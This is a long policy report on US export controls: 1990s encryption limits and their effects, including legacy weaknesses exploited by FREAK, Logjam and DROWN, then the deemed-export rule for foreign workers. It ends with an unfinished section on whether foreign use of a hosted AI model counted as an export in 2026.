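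Companies could try to get around this by selling programs that let customers plug in encryption bought elsewhere. The State Department and the NSA treated such a program as a munition even if it contained no encryption. The National Research Council described a major American software company that sold its main product in modules and could find no sensible way to comply with this rule, so its American customers also got much weaker encryption.

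The controls weakened the default encryption in two of the best-known products of the time, even for Americans. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but many would not. Netscape's freely downloadable browser also had 40-bit encryption until July 1996, and far more Americans used it than the stronger version sold in shops.

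Forty-bit keys gave weak protection even in 1995. That year a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key to a message sent with Netscape's export-grade encryption in eight days. A student at MIT soon did the same with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

Foreign manufacturers did not fill the gap. American firms accounted for more than half of world sales in information technology, and in 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign maker. The hundreds of foreign products in the surveys were mostly separate security tools, which people used less because they were less convenient. The two agencies also acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software, which would have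 served the aim of delaying encryption.

The committee that wrote the National Research Council's report was well placed to judge, since Congress had asked for the study and 13 of the 16 members held security clearances. They wanted looser controls but concluded that the existing ones had had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". Some campaigners agreed. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by GILC, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development of encryption. Diffie and Landau, who also opposed the policy, made the strongest claim, that the United States tried for fifty years to prevent widespread encryption and succeeded for forty.

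### Testing the two accounts

The forty years need a discount, since the controls could hardly have suppressed a civilian market that barely existed before the 1970s.

The ideal test would compare the 1990s with the same decade without US controls, which nobody can observe. Other countries are a poor substitute because, as the 1996 government study found, every major producer of commercial encryption restricted exports to some extent, and most countries depended on American software.

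Americans at home look like a better comparison, because they could legally use encryption of any strength, but few did. The National Research Council took this as a sign that indifference to security might explain low use abroad as much as export law did, and thought both probably contributed. But the comparison understates the effect of the controls, since many Americans used software that its makers had weakened for export.

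Web browsers offer the clearest evidence of a delay. Netscape and Microsoft (1996) both offered 128-bit browsers for download by the summer of 1996. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported that Netscape offered its 128-bit browser around the world in 23 languages soon after the rules of January 2000. The company already had the software and wanted to distribute it, so the law had almost certainly stopped it from doing so earlier. The delay was about three and a half years for ordinary foreign users, but shorter for those who used a foreign server, a product like Baltimore's or a bank that qualified for one of the earlier concessions.

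This delay also reduced the use of strong encryption, because browsers encrypt automatically. The stronger American version of Navigator used 128-bit keys by default when it connected to an American server. Foreign users with that version would have had the same protection on sites that supported it, without learning anything about encryption.

E-mail, however, is evidence that the controls made less difference. PGP was free, strong and available inside and outside the United States for most of the 1990s, yet few people encrypted their mail. After the United States relaxed the controls, Diffie and Landau still described the share of the world's communications that encryption protected as "minuscule". They blamed this only partly on politics. Encryption was also hard to build into communication systems, and it required large investments that paid off only once nearly everybody had it. They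 acknowledged that American companies would have paid to make separate domestic versions if customers at home had cared enough about security.

Someone who thinks the controls delayed strong encryption could reply that mail programs were developed while the controls were in force, and that a missing feature is hard to add once millions of people are used to working without it. This is plausible, and it would mean that the controls kept slowing adoption after the government relaxed them. But it is almost impossible to test, because any later failure to encrypt would count as evidence for it.

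Patents also make it harder to isolate the effect of the controls. PGP and many other American products relied on the RSA method, and until September 2000 anyone who used it in the United States needed permission from the patent holder. MIT could give PGP away only for non-commercial use. The patent did not apply abroad, so it cannot directly explain why foreigners used so little encryption, but it may have discouraged American companies from building encryption into the software those foreigners bought. The patent expired eight months after the main relaxation of the controls, so either event could have caused a later rise in American use.

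Telephones provide even less evidence. Software that turned a computer into a secure telephone existed in the 1990s, and MIT's page for PGP mentioned one example, PGPfone. But the security of ordinary telephones depended partly on network equipment. The government did not lift the controls on that equipment in 2000 as it did for browsers, because the new rules did not class it as retail. The 2000 change therefore does not offer a clear before-and-after comparison for telephones.

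There is good evidence that the controls delayed browsers with strong encryption by years. There is only weak evidence that they were the main reason people did not encrypt their e-mail or calls, and almost none that they kept encryption from capable governments. Major powers designed their own, and according to the National Research Council, some foreign targets of interest to the United States in 1996 already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice.

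### What a government can gain by delay

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline. The export controls were meant to delay that decline, and they also gave the officials an early look at new products.

If availability matters most, a control can work only until the first good copy gets out or a foreigner writes an equivalent. After that, it mainly burdens exporters and people who obey the law. A government that fears a few skilled and determined adversaries should therefore concentrate on the period before release and be ready to drop the control after that.

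If defaults matter most, a control can keep working for years after copies have leaked, because it applies to manufacturers, who are few and easy to find. But this works only if domestic companies dominate the market, the feature is hard to add later, and most buyers do not care enough to look elsewhere. The United States was losing those advantages by the late 1990s, as online commerce gave ordinary businesses a reason to demand encryption and companies such as Brokat began to supply it.

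Such a control may not delay the people the government fears most. The National Research Council expected rich governments and large corporations to be the most likely to develop their own encryption, leaving smaller companies and poorer governments more dependent on what they could buy. An intelligence agency can still learn a great deal from their communications. A government trying to keep a dangerous ability from its strongest rivals gains much less, unless those rivals never get a copy, as with a hosted AI model.

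## What did the encryption controls cost users in the United States?

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Americans could legally use encryption of any strength within the United States, and programs that did nothing but encrypt were available to them at any strength. But most people got encryption as a feature of a browser, an operating system or a database, and the council's committee concluded that the export controls had weakened many of those products for American users too.

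### Why an export rule weakened products at home

A company that wanted to sell strong encryption to Americans and still sell abroad had to keep two editions of its product. Writing the second edition was fairly cheap, but manufacturing, marketing, supporting and maintaining both cost more. A database program that ran on 50 kinds of computer would need 100 versions.

A domestic edition therefore made sense only if its extra sales at home covered these costs. They usually didn't, given how much companies sold abroad and how few Americans chose software for its encryption. The committee found that major companies tended to offer a "lowest common denominator" product that would pass export review and still sell in the United States. The FBI reached a similar conclusion in its written evidence.

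Manufacturers already adapted their products to foreign languages, voltages and safety standards, but the encryption controls gave them much more trouble. The committee attributed this to licensing decisions that nobody could predict. Officials sometimes had classified reasons that they could not tell the applicant, and no independent body heard appeals. Companies responded by staying well inside the limits. One removed all the encryption from a product, even though the rules would probably have let it export the part that checked users' identities. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

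The government may have wanted this effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress, the Clinton administration used the export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since most companies would not pay for separate domestic and export versions.

Netscape's two editions are a good test of the committee's explanation because the company, the product and the law were the same for both. Netscape sold the strong edition in American shops but at first offered only the weak one on the internet, where it could not easily tell who was downloading.

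### A strong browser needed a strong partner

Buying the better edition did not always give Americans stronger encryption. When a browser contacts a website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server picks one that it also supports. Netscape's shop edition supported 128-bit keys but also kept 40-bit ones so that it could communicate with export software. An American who used it to visit a foreign site with an export-grade server got 40-bit encryption.

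American websites also had good reason to keep accepting weak 40-bit connections. A shop that refused them would have turned away most of its foreign customers and the many Americans who used the free browser.

Companies with offices abroad were also at risk, because an intruder can attack a network wherever its protection is weakest. The National Research Council described a break-in at a multinational's office in China, where the intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but an export licence was harder to get because a Chinese company owned the site. An American company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had said approval would be a formality. Until February 1996, even travellers taking encryption software abroad on a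 laptop for personal use needed a temporary export licence.

### What 40 bits were worth

A machine that tests r keys a second needs 2ⁿ/r seconds to try every n-bit key. On average, it finds the right one halfway through. The table uses a rate of 88 billion keys a second, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported for a machine it built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
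|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The last figure is about nine billion times the age of the universe. The times for 40 and 128 bits are illustrations, because EFF's machine could test only 56-bit DES keys and other ciphers need more or less work per key.

Public demonstrations between 1995 and early 1999 followed the same pattern.

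| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| February to June 1997 | 56 bits | Many computers working together over the internet | 4 months |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | 50,000 processors working together over the internet | 40 days |
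| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine, costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers | 22 hours 15 minutes |

Luck affected how long these searches took. The team in early 1998 had to search about 85 percent of the keys, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*. EFF found its key after searching roughly a quarter of them. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that the January 1999 team was testing 245 billion keys a second when it succeeded.

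The 16 extra bits in a DES key made it impractical to try every key with ordinary equipment. The graphics computer of 1996 tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed some 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. EFF designed its own chips instead. Rambus' *DES Key Search* describes more than 37,000 search units working at once and says most of the budget went to research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less. EFF's machine broke its 56-bit key five months before Commerce relaxed its controls on 56-bit exports.

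Most online shoppers probably lost little, because few thieves would have used an $83,000 computer for eight days to steal one card number. But the same search was cheap for someone seeking a company's negotiating position or designs, and an eavesdropper could also record messages and wait for computers to improve. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) reported testing 515 million keys a second on a $400 graphics card, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes.

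### Weak settings that outlived the rules

The export rules also weakened the step in which a browser and a server agree on a secret key before encrypting any messages. Browsers and servers do this with public-key methods such as RSA, which the rules limited to 512 bits in exportable software. Attackers can break these methods with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every 512-bit number. One shortcut is to factor the number on which an RSA key depends, and researchers first factored one of this size in 1999.

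In 1999, engineers published TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL. It included the export-grade encryption methods because the export rules were still in force. Later versions of TLS dropped these methods, but many programs kept the code so that they could connect to older programs.

Specialists thought these leftovers were harmless. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, set out their reasons in *Attack of the week* (2015). A modern browser and server would choose strong encryption anyway, hardly any servers were thought to offer the weak kind, and factoring a new key for every connection would be too much work. In March 2015, researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK that overcame all three obstacles. It works as follows:

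1. A browser asks a website for a connection using ordinary RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network between them intercepts the request and asks the site for export-grade RSA instead.
2. If the server still supports this, it replies with a temporary 512-bit key and signs it with its strong permanent key.
3. The attacker forwards the reply. The browser never asked for an export key and should reject it, but a programming error made many browsers accept it.
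4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took hours on rented computers, and can then impersonate the site and read what the user sends.

Many servers reused the temporary key for days, so the attacker could factor it once and attack many connections. Slides from a talk at the French security association OSSIR (2015) list nsa.gov among the vulnerable sites.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret using a large prime number that anyone may know. The export version used a 512-bit prime. The attacker again changes the browser's request into one for the export version, and the server sends the small prime. The browser goes ahead because the reply looks like an ordinary one. The fault was in TLS itself, and it affected every modern browser.

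Breaking Diffie-Hellman takes a long calculation that depends only on the prime, followed by a short one for each connection. Many servers used the same prime, so after doing the long calculation for the most common 512-bit prime, the researchers could attack 80 percent of the servers that supported the export version.

Export-grade encryption was only one cause of DROWN, an attack that researchers announced in March 2016. The attack uses SSLv2, a 1995 version of SSL that its successor replaced within about a year. The attacker records modern connections to a website, then finds a server with the same private key that still accepts SSLv2. The attacker sends that server altered copies of a recorded message containing an encrypted secret, and each reply depends on what the server got when it decrypted the copy. With export-grade settings, only 40 bits of the key protecting the reply are secret,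 so the attacker can try them all and learn something about the original message. After about 40,000 of these probes, the attacker can decrypt roughly one in 1,000 recorded connections. Aviram and colleagues did the computing in less than eight hours on rented machines, for $440.

The export rules contributed the 40-bit key to this attack. If the keys had 128 secret bits, the attacker could not work out what the replies meant. But SSLv2 had other serious flaws, the attack also depends on an RSA message format whose weakness had been public since 1998, and organisations chose to use one private key on several servers. Sharing keys roughly doubled the share of vulnerable servers, since 17 percent of secure web servers accepted SSLv2 but 33 percent were vulnerable. A faster version of DROWN needs no large search and takes under a minute. It relies on errors in the OpenSSL library that let an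 attacker mix export and ordinary settings, so the rules contributed to it less directly.

The next table compares the three attacks. The figures for popular sites under FREAK come from Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. A server is trusted if browsers accept its identity certificate.

| Attack | Setting left from the export rules | Other causes | Popular sites vulnerable | Trusted web servers vulnerable | Source |
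|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA | Programming error in browsers | 10% | 37% | *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*; OSSIR |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | Flaw in TLS | 8.4% | 3.4% | Adrian and colleagues |
| DROWN (general version) | 40-bit keys in SSLv2 | Obsolete protocol, old message format, shared private keys | 25% | 22% | Aviram and colleagues |

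These percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, not how many people lost anything. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe anyone had used their method before they published it. Repairs could be quick. The share of trusted servers offering export-grade RSA fell from 37 percent in March 2015 to 6.5 percent by the time of the OSSIR talk in June.

*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), by a co-discoverer of Logjam and DROWN, argues that the export rules weakened the design of protocols enough to harm people with modern software. The weak settings did come from those rules, but companies had been free for 15 years to remove them and kept them for compatibility. Outdated encryption also survives without any law requiring it. The export rules had not required anyone to use the most common 1,024-bit prime, yet the Logjam team estimated that a government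 could break it and then eavesdrop on 18 percent of the million most popular secure sites.

### Estimates of lost sales

In the 1990s, opponents of the controls talked more about money than security. The best-known estimate came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. The group predicted that American companies would lose up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30 percent of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected that year, according to the newspaper brief *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996).

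The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington, published a wider range in April 1998. Its low estimate was $35 billion over five years, as reported by Gillogly (1998) in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. Its high estimate was $96 billion, according to a news item that McCullagh (1998) passed on in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*. The institute counted lost sales and indirect losses, such as the money companies could have saved by moving to cheaper networks if they had trusted the security. The study's lead author called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a campaign paper against the controls, cites the same study as estimating that they would cost consumers $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion in 1999 alone.

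These numbers are weak evidence, mainly because they depend on what counts as an encryption sale. If a foreign bank rejects an American computer system over its 40-bit keys, the loss could be the price of a security program or the price of the whole system. The National Research Council found plausible arguments for a market ranging from several hundred million dollars a year to the value of all hardware and software that might include encryption. The $60 billion estimate was based on computer systems and relied on an assumption about how many customers would go elsewhere. The companies that paid for the study also wanted the controls lifted.

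Other estimates give more reason for doubt. *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000), by Craig Elwell, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, cited a 1995 study that put lost exports from all American export controls at $10 billion to $40 billion. That is well below the industry's figure of $60 billion for encryption alone, although the industry's figure was a forecast for a later and larger market. For compulsory key escrow, a form of key recovery, the Economic Strategy Institute's high estimate added $44 billion over five years, or about $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had put the cost to consumers at $200 million to $2 billion a year.

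Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the loss to the country. Elwell pointed out that the workers and capital that would have produced a lost export usually produce something else, though less profitably. From studies of other trade policies, he guessed that the national loss was 5 to 35 percent of the lost exports. For $60 billion in lost exports, that would be $3 billion to $21 billion. He added that the cost could be much larger if the controls slowed innovation, but thought this very uncertain.

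None of these estimates includes a dollar value for the weaker security of Americans who used export-grade software. The controls almost certainly cost some companies sales, but the evidence that they weakened products in the United States is much better than the evidence for any particular dollar figure.

### How a restriction on some users reaches everyone

A company facing a rule about foreign customers can make separate products, give everyone the restricted version, or withdraw the feature. It will separate its customers if that costs less than the business it would otherwise lose. That cost includes checking who customers are, maintaining two products and risking a penalty for mistakes. If separating them costs too much, the restriction also affects customers the rule doesn't cover. In an extreme case, Anthropic shut down two models for all users in June 2026.

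The history of encryption controls suggests that they are most likely to harm domestic users when a product's maker doesn't know who its users are, or when the restricted and unrestricted editions have to work together. Banks bought from suppliers who knew them and had contracts with them, so the government could exempt banks and the suppliers could tell who qualified. Browser makers gave their product to millions of strangers, and had to build the weak methods into the strong edition so that the two editions could work together. If a product's users don't need to communicate with one another, its maker avoids the second problem but still has to know who the users are.

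## How has the deemed-export rule worked in companies and laboratories?

The deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Unlike browser makers in the 1990s, who did not know who their users were, employers know their staff and often sponsor their visas, so a nationality test should be easiest to apply in the workplace. Even so, government reviewers found that a handful of companies filed most of the licence applications and that officials had little idea how many other employers should have applied.

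Until 1994, giving technical data to a foreigner inside the United States was an export only if the giver knew or intended that the data would leave the country. The Commerce Department dropped that condition after companies asked for clearer wording. Since then, any release of controlled technology to a foreign person has counted as an export, on the theory that people may take what they learn home with them. The new wording was easier to follow but covered far more, because it applied even when an employer had no reason to suspect the employee. Ten years later, the department's Office of Inspector General looked into how the change had come about and found that BIS had very little on record (*Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*, 2004).

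The United States adopted the rule on its own. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of executives, university leaders and former officials, reported in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that no other member of the international export-control agreements required licenses for such releases. Other governments relied mainly on visa checks.

### An engineer and a chip design

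Suppose a Chinese citizen with an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, joins a chip company in Texas and needs design data for an advanced processor. The company first classifies the data. Know-how for designing a listed chip falls under 3E001, a code in the electronics category. Giving her a finished chip would not be a deemed export.

The company then looks up whether sending the data to her country would require a licence. If she had become a Canadian citizen before moving to Texas, she would count as Canadian and probably not need one, since most exports to Canada are not controlled. A licence exception may also apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described one in *Department of Commerce Controls over Transfers of Technology to Foreign Nationals Need Improvement* (2002). It let citizens of India, Pakistan and Israel work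 without a licence on technology that the government controlled only for national security reasons, so an Indian engineer in the same job might not have needed one.

If no exception applies, the company must apply for a licence before it shows a foreign employee the data. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application covers one person. The company sends the employee's passport, visa and work permit, a résumé that explains any gaps, a letter describing exactly what the employee will do with the data, and a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep the data from foreign staff who have no licence. The company must also state the value of the export on the form, where it may enter one dollar.

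The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. In 2004 the FBI checked every name too. The CIA had stopped reviewing these applications in October 2001 because it had found so little. BIS officers searched a CIA database instead, and told the inspector general that they had had no hits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the licence conditions, which can be very detailed. An older version of its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* lists standard conditions for chip design. A foreign engineer could not receive data more advanced than the 65-nanometre generation of chips, or anything on designing the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. She could learn only as much about manufacturing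 as a designer needs to work with the factory's engineers. Her employer had to monitor her use of powerful computers, and the licence ran for two years.

Under the 2024 conditions, the employer reports every year on the employee's job and immigration status, and she signs a promise not to pass the technology on without permission. The licence lapses if her visa does. She no longer needs a licence if she becomes a permanent resident, even though the data and her ties to China may not have changed.

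### Open research and the people outside the rule

The inspector general thought the exemption for permanent residents was a weakness. The reason for the exemption seems to have been that permanent residents have committed themselves to the United States, but they never have to become citizens and can travel home as often as they like.

The exclusions for information matter more to universities. The EAR exclude published material, the contents of certain patent applications, and anything a university teaches in a course listed in its catalogue. A university could teach foreign graduate students to design high-performance machine tools without a licence, but a company would need one to teach them the same material in a private course.

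The broadest exclusion is for fundamental research. It follows a presidential directive of 21 September 1985, which said that the results of such research should be as unrestricted as possible and that the government should classify whatever it needs to protect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community". A Chinese graduate student can therefore join a university project without a licence if the team plans to publish, but a company that hires the same student to develop a secret product cannot use the exclusion.

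The exclusion exists because open research probably helps the United States more than it helps its rivals. The White House reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks. But the boundary is vague. None of the officials and academics whom the inspector general's staff met could clearly separate basic and applied research from development, which the exclusion does not cover. In practice they asked whether anyone had restricted publication. The inspector general objected that anyone can say they plan to publish and later decide not to.

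Encryption had its own, looser rules. Companies could show source code to foreign colleagues in the United States without a licence and, from 2000, could also share encryption know-how with foreign employees there.

### The fight over birthplace and laboratory equipment

In 2004 the inspector general proposed two changes that would have brought far more people under the rule. The first was to require a licence for anyone born in a country to which the technology was controlled, regardless of their current citizenship. BIS considered only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, even if they had kept an earlier nationality. The State Department, which licenses military technology, counted every nationality a person currently held. The inspector general's proposal would have gone further still by also covering people who had given up the citizenship they were born with.

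The second change concerned laboratory equipment. The fundamental-research exclusion covers the results of research, but know-how for using a controlled machine can still need a licence. The EAR defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some senior licensing officials took this to mean that know-how counted only if it covered all six activities, which hardly any student or researcher needs. The inspector general thought any one should be enough. Technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more was on the control list because they can help make biological weapons. Two of the nine universities the inspector general's staff visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres that were open to students and staff.

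Research universities had the most to lose from the second change. COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), issued by two university associations, said the recommendations caused "grave concern". In March 2005 BIS asked for public comment on both proposed changes and received 311 replies. Many argued that changing the definition of "use" would extend the rule to routine work by foreign students and employees, and that compliance would be a large and mostly needless burden.

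BIS withdrew the proposals on 31 May 2006. It concluded that a person's chosen citizenship or residency is a better indicator of affiliation than place of birth. It also confirmed that know-how had to cover all six activities. BIS stressed in guidance on the decision that the notice had not changed any provision of the EAR.

The advisory committee pointed out that this still left a loophole, because two people working together could each learn three of the six activities and never need a licence. The notice also did not end the confusion inside the government. The National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, followed Commerce's advice and applied for 37 licences. Commerce processed them over 17 months before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

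In 2007, the advisory committee that BIS had set up after the withdrawal recommended replacing the whole system. Under its proposal, officials would first assess a person's probable loyalty from birthplace, past residence, citizenship and activities. They would refuse access to classified information and to a short list of technologies of great military importance. Other technology would need no licence if it was readily available abroad or came from fundamental research. Employers that qualified as "trusted entities" could decide for themselves about the remaining technology, subject to yearly audits.

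The committee wanted to control much less technology but examine each person much more closely. In NFTC (2008), an exporters' association and eleven other business groups questioned whether this was practical. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported that BIS had begun talks with other agencies, but BIS did not replace the system. Under the 2024 guidelines, whether a person needs a licence still depends on their latest citizenship or permanent residency. If they need one, BIS also asks for their birthplace and all other citizenships, which officials can consider when they assess the risk of diversion.

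### Few applications and almost no refusals

GAO reviewed the deemed-export rule again in *Improvements Needed to Prevent Unauthorized Technology Releases to Foreign Nationals in the United States* (2011). The table compares its two reviews with those of the inspector general and the advisory committee.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2002 | Licences and immigration records from fiscal year 2001; 11 firms with licences and 15 without | Search all immigration data for people who may need licences; check whether firms obey licence conditions |
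| Inspector general, 2004 | Rules and licences from 2000 to 2003; five companies, nine universities and two Commerce science agencies | Count country of birth; broaden "use"; contact employers that never apply; inspect licence holders |
| Advisory committee, 2007 | 45 presentations at six meetings; visits to companies and laboratories | Replace the licensing process; teach more employers about the rule |
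| GAO, 2011 | Licences, visas and penalties from 2004 to 2009; 33 companies, universities and other organisations | Estimate how many visa holders should have had licences; report to Congress on earlier recommendations |

The advisory committee published the fullest series of licence figures. Its count of processing days leaves out time when an application was on hold.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Rejected | Processing days |
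|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 4 | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 9 | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 6 | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 4 | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 1 | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | Under 1% | 40 |

Commerce returned nearly all the other applications without a decision, usually because they were incomplete or the employer did not need a licence. GAO's later figures count people instead of applications, and only people from 13 "countries of concern". Commerce licensed 572 of them in 2008 and 568 in 2009.

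Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that they would have opposed many applications without the conditions, which suggests that the process was more than a formality despite the few refusals. Commerce was lenient even towards citizens of countries under near-total embargo. From 2000 to 2003 it approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis, although its general policy was to deny exports to both countries. Its lawyers had advised in 1997 that the laws against exports to Iran and Iraq did not apply to those countries' citizens abroad.

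A few companies filed most of the applications. Four filed more than 60 percent of them in 2003, and three filed 54 percent in 2006. Some concentration is natural, because large chip and computer makers hire many foreign engineers and handle a lot of controlled technology. But high-technology companies across the country employed foreigners, and the advisory committee concluded that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had found ways to stay outside it.

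### The employers that did not apply

GAO's best-known evidence of missing license applications is a comparison with visas. From 2004 to 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in engineering, computing and science for people from the 13 countries. In that period, Commerce licensed 3,178 people from those countries, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of visas.

This comparison makes the gap look larger than it was. GAO acknowledged that not every visa holder needs to be covered by a licence. About 818,000 of the visas went to citizens of one country, only 444 of whom were covered by licences. GAO did not name the country, but it was probably India, whose citizens could use the exception for national-security technology. Excluding that country raises the share covered by licences to about 1.2 percent. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and GAO's main recommendation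 in 2011 was that Commerce find out.

Direct evidence that employers did not know the rule is more convincing. The inspector general found that two of the Commerce Department's own science agencies did not realise the rule could cover know-how for using controlled equipment in fundamental research. One of them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a controlled machine tool and could not say which foreign researchers had access to it. In 2011, officials and most of the organisations GAO interviewed said that many small and medium-sized companies, especially in biotechnology, had never heard of the rule. Commerce had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008, but after a budget cut it reached only about 11 percent of them.

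Commerce also cut back its searches for violations. In 2001 its analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications and referred 160 cases to field offices, but it could not tell GAO the outcome of every case. By 2009 it was screening only 150 applications, and it referred one. Officials said that working from tips led to better investigations, but they gave GAO no documents to support this. Even the 2001 screening did not cover at least 15,000 people from countries of concern who were already in the United States and switched to H-1B status in scientific and technical fields that year.

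The government later used the visa process to tell employers about the rule. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research employer's guide for its staff, explains that the petition for certain work visas now requires the employer to certify whether the worker will need an export licence. An employer that fills in the form cannot easily claim ignorance of the rule, but the government still depends on the employer to classify its technology correctly.

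### Conversations that nobody can inspect

Commerce rarely checked whether firms followed the conditions of their licences. In 2002 its field staff told GAO that they seldom visited firms to check. They lacked the training to judge whether a chip design was more advanced than a licence allowed, and they had no way to monitor what a foreign engineer and her colleagues said to each other. Officials added that the licensing system assumes firms are honest. Commerce set up a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 but ended it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

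Prosecutors face the same difficulty, because a conversation leaves no shipping record. Investigators normally need a source inside the company to show what the employer knew and intended. By 2006 only one deemed-export case had gone to trial, according to a counterintelligence report that the advisory committee quoted. In that case, a company whose main shareholder was a state-controlled Chinese firm had trained three Chinese citizens in controlled manufacturing methods without licences.

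Fines and settlements were somewhat more common. From 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, an average of about $164,000 each. The largest fine was $560,000. Three investigations involved criminal violations, and Commerce suspended the export privileges of one company and two individuals for 20 years. These cases show that some employers broke the rule and that the government could punish them, but not how many others broke it.

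### Security gained and talent lost

Defenders of the rule argue that it makes employers decide who may see what, and write it down. The advisory committee heard from Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, and thought their plans for protecting technology were well designed. But these companies said that their trade secrets were vital to their business, so they would have guarded them without the rule. Commerce's enforcement staff told GAO that many smaller employers had no such protections. The rule could improve security most at those employers, but they are also the least likely to know about it.

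How much technology foreign employees take home is very uncertain. GAO's 2006 review of universities, *Agencies Should Assess Vulnerabilities and Improve Guidance for Protecting Export-Controlled Information at Universities*, cites an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". A 2006 Defense Department report on attempts to collect technology from American defence companies attributed 34 percent of the attempts to simple requests for information, 32 percent to attempted purchases, and only 1 percent to foreign employees. These figures suggest that the deemed-export rule addresses a small part of the collection that security officials detect. Employees may account for more of the collection that goes undetected, since a stranger's e-mail is much easier to notice than what a colleague remembers.

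A licence can keep a foreign engineer from learning the most sensitive parts of a technology, if her employer follows the conditions. But critics point out that it cannot remove what she has already learned, and her signed promise not to disclose it is hard to enforce once she has left the country. The advisory committee objected more broadly that most of the knowledge was available from other countries anyway. It named fields in which foreigners led, such as solar energy in Japan and Germany, but did not measure how much of the controlled technology people could get elsewhere.

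The claim that the rule drives away skilled immigrants has the least data behind it. The advisory committee noted that non-citizens earned two-thirds of American engineering doctorates, and it cited a survey in which 65 percent of manufacturers reported shortages of engineers and scientists. These figures show how much the country could lose if the rule deterred foreigners, but not whether it deterred them. The committee illustrated the harm with a hypothetical researcher whose licence barred her from part of her own project. The rule did cause some delay. In 2002 an engineer might have waited nearly three months to start the controlled part of her job. By 2005 the wait had fallen to 40 days, and Commerce hardly ever refused a licence.

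However, the licence figures would not include the most serious harm if employers avoided applying for licences by hiring someone else or moving the research abroad. The advisory committee warned of both, and companies and universities had good reason to emphasise them when they asked for looser rules. None of the four reviews measured how often either happened.

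## Is letting a foreign person use a hosted AI model an export?

Letting a foreign person use a hosted AI model was probably not an export under the EAR as they stood in June 2026. The deemed-export rule is about learning how a controlled thing works, and someone who types questions into a hosted model normally learns nothing about how the model works. The Commerce Department nevertheless imposed a licence requirement for such use on 12 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this step unprecedented. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later, apparently before any court had ruled on it, so the question is still open.

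### The order of 12 June and its reversal

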